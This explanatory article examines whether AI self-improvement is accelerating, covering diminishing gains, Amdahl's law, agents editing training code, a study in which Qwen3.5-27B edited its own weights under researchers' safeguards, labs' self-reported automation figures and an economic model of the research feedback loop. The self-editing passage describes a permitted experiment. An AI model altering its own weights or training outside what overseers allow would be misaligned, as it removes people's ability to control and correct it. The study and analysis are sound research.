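A self-improving agent can keep improving at a steady or slowing rate. SICA's score rose by 21 points in its first four rounds and by at most 15 in the next ten. Improvement speeds up only if each new version makes the next gain larger than the last, or achieves it in less time or with fewer resources.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether improvement is speeding up. A score can't rise above 100%, and the unsolved tasks tend to be the hard ones, so gains shrink near the top even if the agent is becoming a better programmer. A fairer test would give improvers from different rounds the same program, model and budget, and compare how much each one raises the program's score on held-out tasks. If the improver from round 20 adds 4 points per $1,000 of computing and the one from round 40 adds 6, self-improvement is accelerating. In the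 closest published test, *Hyperagents* transferred learned improvers to a new task, which gave a head start but no clearly better final agent.

### When each gain is smaller than the last

Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some open-ended scale, and every later round adds 0.6 times as much as the one before. The total can never pass

$$10 + 6 + 3.6 + 2.16 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-0.6} = 25$$

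A higher ratio raises the ceiling, but only a ratio of 1 or more removes it.

| Ratio of each gain to the last | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | none |

It is hard to tell from the early rounds which row a system is in. If the first gain is 10 points, the second is 9 points with a ratio of 0.9 and 11 with a ratio of 1.1. A test with a standard error of 5 points is too imprecise to distinguish the two.

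Quicker rounds don't raise the ceiling either, but the system reaches it sooner. Speed matters much more when the gains hold steady. If every round adds 10 points, the first takes 10 days, and each later round takes 0.6 times as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 25 days. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth as singular when it becomes infinite in a finite time, and shows that this can't happen unless the time per round falls rapidly toward zero. If training or testing means a round can never take less than a day, growth in this example settles at 10 points a day. AlphaEvolve's loop through Gemini takes months and has saved 1% of a training run.

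### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project, and an AI system makes it ten times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/10} = \frac{1}{0.64} \approx 1.56$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time, the project would run only 1.67 times as fast. A second tenfold improvement in coding would add just 6%, because coding would by then take up little of the project's time. Rounds that all improve the same step therefore produce shrinking gains, as in the table above, until somebody speeds up a different step.

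Anthropic says human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### An agent that edits training code

The DGM and its successors leave the model unchanged, but other loops change how a model is trained, or its weights. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a small public example called *autoresearch* (2026). An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training, and keeps the change if the *validation loss* falls. This loss measures how badly the new model predicts text it didn't see in training.

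Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared this agent with ordinary tuning programs. They took 14 settings from Karpathy's training script, such as network depth and learning rates, and gave each method 24 hours on one chip, in five-minute trials. The table gives the lowest loss each method found, averaged over three runs.

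| Method | Validation loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | 0.991 |
| Random settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent that picks the 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 |
| Agent that edits the code, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 |
| Agent that edits the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical tuning program | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of tuning program and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The agent did badly when it could only pick settings, and much better when it could rewrite the code. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent still falls short of the best classical method. With Opus 4.6, though, the gap is 0.0002 and each method's results vary by about 0.002 to 0.003 between runs, so the two are tied. The comparison also leaves out the time the language models spend writing their proposals, which favors the agents.

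The hybrid lets a classical program called CMA-ES run the search and shows its internal state to a language model in 30% of the trials. The language model almost always replaces the program's suggestion with its own. The hybrid worked even with a Qwen model of only 0.8 billion weights, which was too weak to improve the training code by editing it. Ferreira and colleagues think the two have complementary strengths, because the language model has learned how such networks usually behave and the classical program keeps better track of what has already failed. Two methods that used a language model inside the tuning loop had access to the full history of failures, but they still ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, about as often as random settings did (56%).

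Autoresearch provides limited evidence about whether improvement accelerates. The model it trains has about 50 million weights and plays no part in the editing, so improving that model doesn't improve the next edit. Ferreira and colleagues also saw no meaningful improvement after about 300 trials, or roughly one day's work.

### Can a model edit its own weights?

Earlier self-training systems let a model write its training material but left the weight changes to ordinary training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, for example, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) have a model generate its own training data and then train it on that data. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more direct loop, which blocked training and let the model edit its weights itself. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, a Python session in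 which it could read and overwrite its weights. The model also received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit.

In one session, the model noticed that most of its answers ran out of space before they finished, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared its *hidden states*, the numbers it computes inside each layer, on finished and unfinished answers, and found a direction $u$ along which they differed. Its first edits, in a late layer, made things worse. It then weakened that direction slightly in the two matrices through which layer 8 writes its output:

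$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,u u^{\top} W$$

This raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. As a safeguard, Fan and colleagues then had a separate program test each edit once on reserved problems before the model chose whether to submit it. In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit changed one setting by the same amount in every layer of one type, and accuracy rose to 63.8% on 490 problems with eight answers each.

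The gain is statistically solid, and much of it seems to come from the model finishing answers it previously didn't. In one example, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. Fixing this kind of fault is useful, but it can only be done once. The result also depended on model size. The 9-billion-weight version of Qwen made random changes to itself, and its score fell from 47.5% to zero.

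Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on each other. Fan and colleagues say the model in use only gets better over the sessions, which is true of the best version so far. The three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order, but three unrelated results would come out in rising order one time in six. No edited model ran a session on itself, which Fan and colleagues list as future work. The experiment shows a single round of self-improvement, repeated from the same start, and can't show whether a second round would gain more or less than the first. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, found no independent replication ten days after the preprint appeared.

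In the same month, the company doubleAI reported in *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a small program to its own network as an extra layer, and its accuracy on two mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%. Here too, the company reports no series of rounds in which each improved model makes the next change.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

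The companies that build the largest models have the most relevant data, and outsiders can't check it. According to Business Standard's summary of what Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025, and engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated producing four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic says these figures probably overstate the real gain.

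Anthropic also described a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week. The agents nearly solved the problem in 800 hours of combined work, about ten times what two people work in a week. People chose the problem and defined what a good answer would be, and the agents designed the experiments.

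In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. If those tasks had taken 26% of the research time and Claude now did them instantly, Amdahl's law implies that research would go $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. A rising share of the work shows that automation is spreading, but the pace of research has to be measured separately.

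OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. It also reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures an input to the research, not how much the research produced.

### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

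Nine economists try to measure the loop as a whole in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They ask when AI progress would be *self-sustaining*, meaning it would keep accelerating with no growth in human labor or computing power. This condition matters because both have been growing very fast, which could by itself make capabilities improve faster. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold.

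The loop has three links:

- Better algorithms make models more capable. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points.
- More capable models make research more productive, by some fraction $\varepsilon$ for each point on the index.
- More research produces better algorithms. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists estimate that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.

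The strength of the loop is the product of the three links. In the units of the paper, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon > 0.15$$

A model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive. One point is Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7.

There is almost no direct evidence on $\varepsilon$, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on engineers' productivity in early 2025 was not clearly above zero. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's employees reported, productivity rises by $(\ln 4)/16 \approx 0.087$, or about 9%, per point. The loop then has a strength of about 0.56, close to the 0.6 in the example of shrinking gains. Such a loop amplifies progress from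 adding people and chips, but progress would slow down without those additions.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and recalculates the strength, which has to exceed 1.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 0.56 |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |
| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, not 3 times | 1.18 |
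| The whole productivity gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |

The economists cite the published tenfold estimate but calibrate with the lower one. They also think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. They expect $\varepsilon$ to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is best read as weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold on average from early 2025 to mid-2026.

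### What could weaken or strengthen the loop

A loop above the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to test and then stalls on the rest. A kernel that already runs at half its possible speed can only get twice as fast. If training consists of two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient.

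Experiments are another likely bottleneck, because agents can propose ideas faster than a laboratory can test them. In 2024, OpenAI already used about 90% of its research computing for work other than final training runs. If ideas can't substitute for experiments, more ideas soon stop helping. The evidence on how far they can substitute is inconclusive. Data may also run short, though AI systems could help produce more.

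In a different feedback loop, better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train better models. This can speed up progress even if AI contributes little to the research, but it is slower and depends on investors, electricity and local consent. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Acceleration might also stay limited to some kinds of work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios that a system can check its own proposals in games, mathematics and coding, but not in most real situations. If he is right, AI could get steadily faster at improving algorithms without getting faster at work that no evaluator can score.

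### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

Much of the public disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR notes that some people, including Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term whenever AI contributes to better AI. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth, or for a process that needs no people.

In a loose sense, recursive self-improvement began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Musk said in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in building xAI's models, and Anthropic told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that it saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement more strictly, as a system designing and developing its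 own successor without people, and says "We are not there yet."

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of such a system by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. His forecast is about automation, and even a fully automated laboratory can still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last. Forecasters asked about speed in August 2025 gave an 8% to 20% chance that growth in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. They answered before most of the laboratories' figures came out, so they might give higher numbers now.

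Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects what he calls lossy self-improvement, in which friction builds up as models grow more complex and people still have to manage them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, sees Anthropic's charts as a sign that research is nearing full autonomy, which he considers extremely dangerous. The charts are compatible with both views because they track how much of the work AI does, while Lambert's argument concerns how hard the remaining work will be.

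In a survey that has not been peer reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues found that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes improve how they make later ones. They found no proof that each round of improvement reliably speeds up the next. This is consistent with the published experiments, though few were designed to detect such a speedup.

The laboratories could settle more of this than anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The most direct evidence on $\varepsilon$ would come from a randomized trial in which a company gives some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compares how much they get done.
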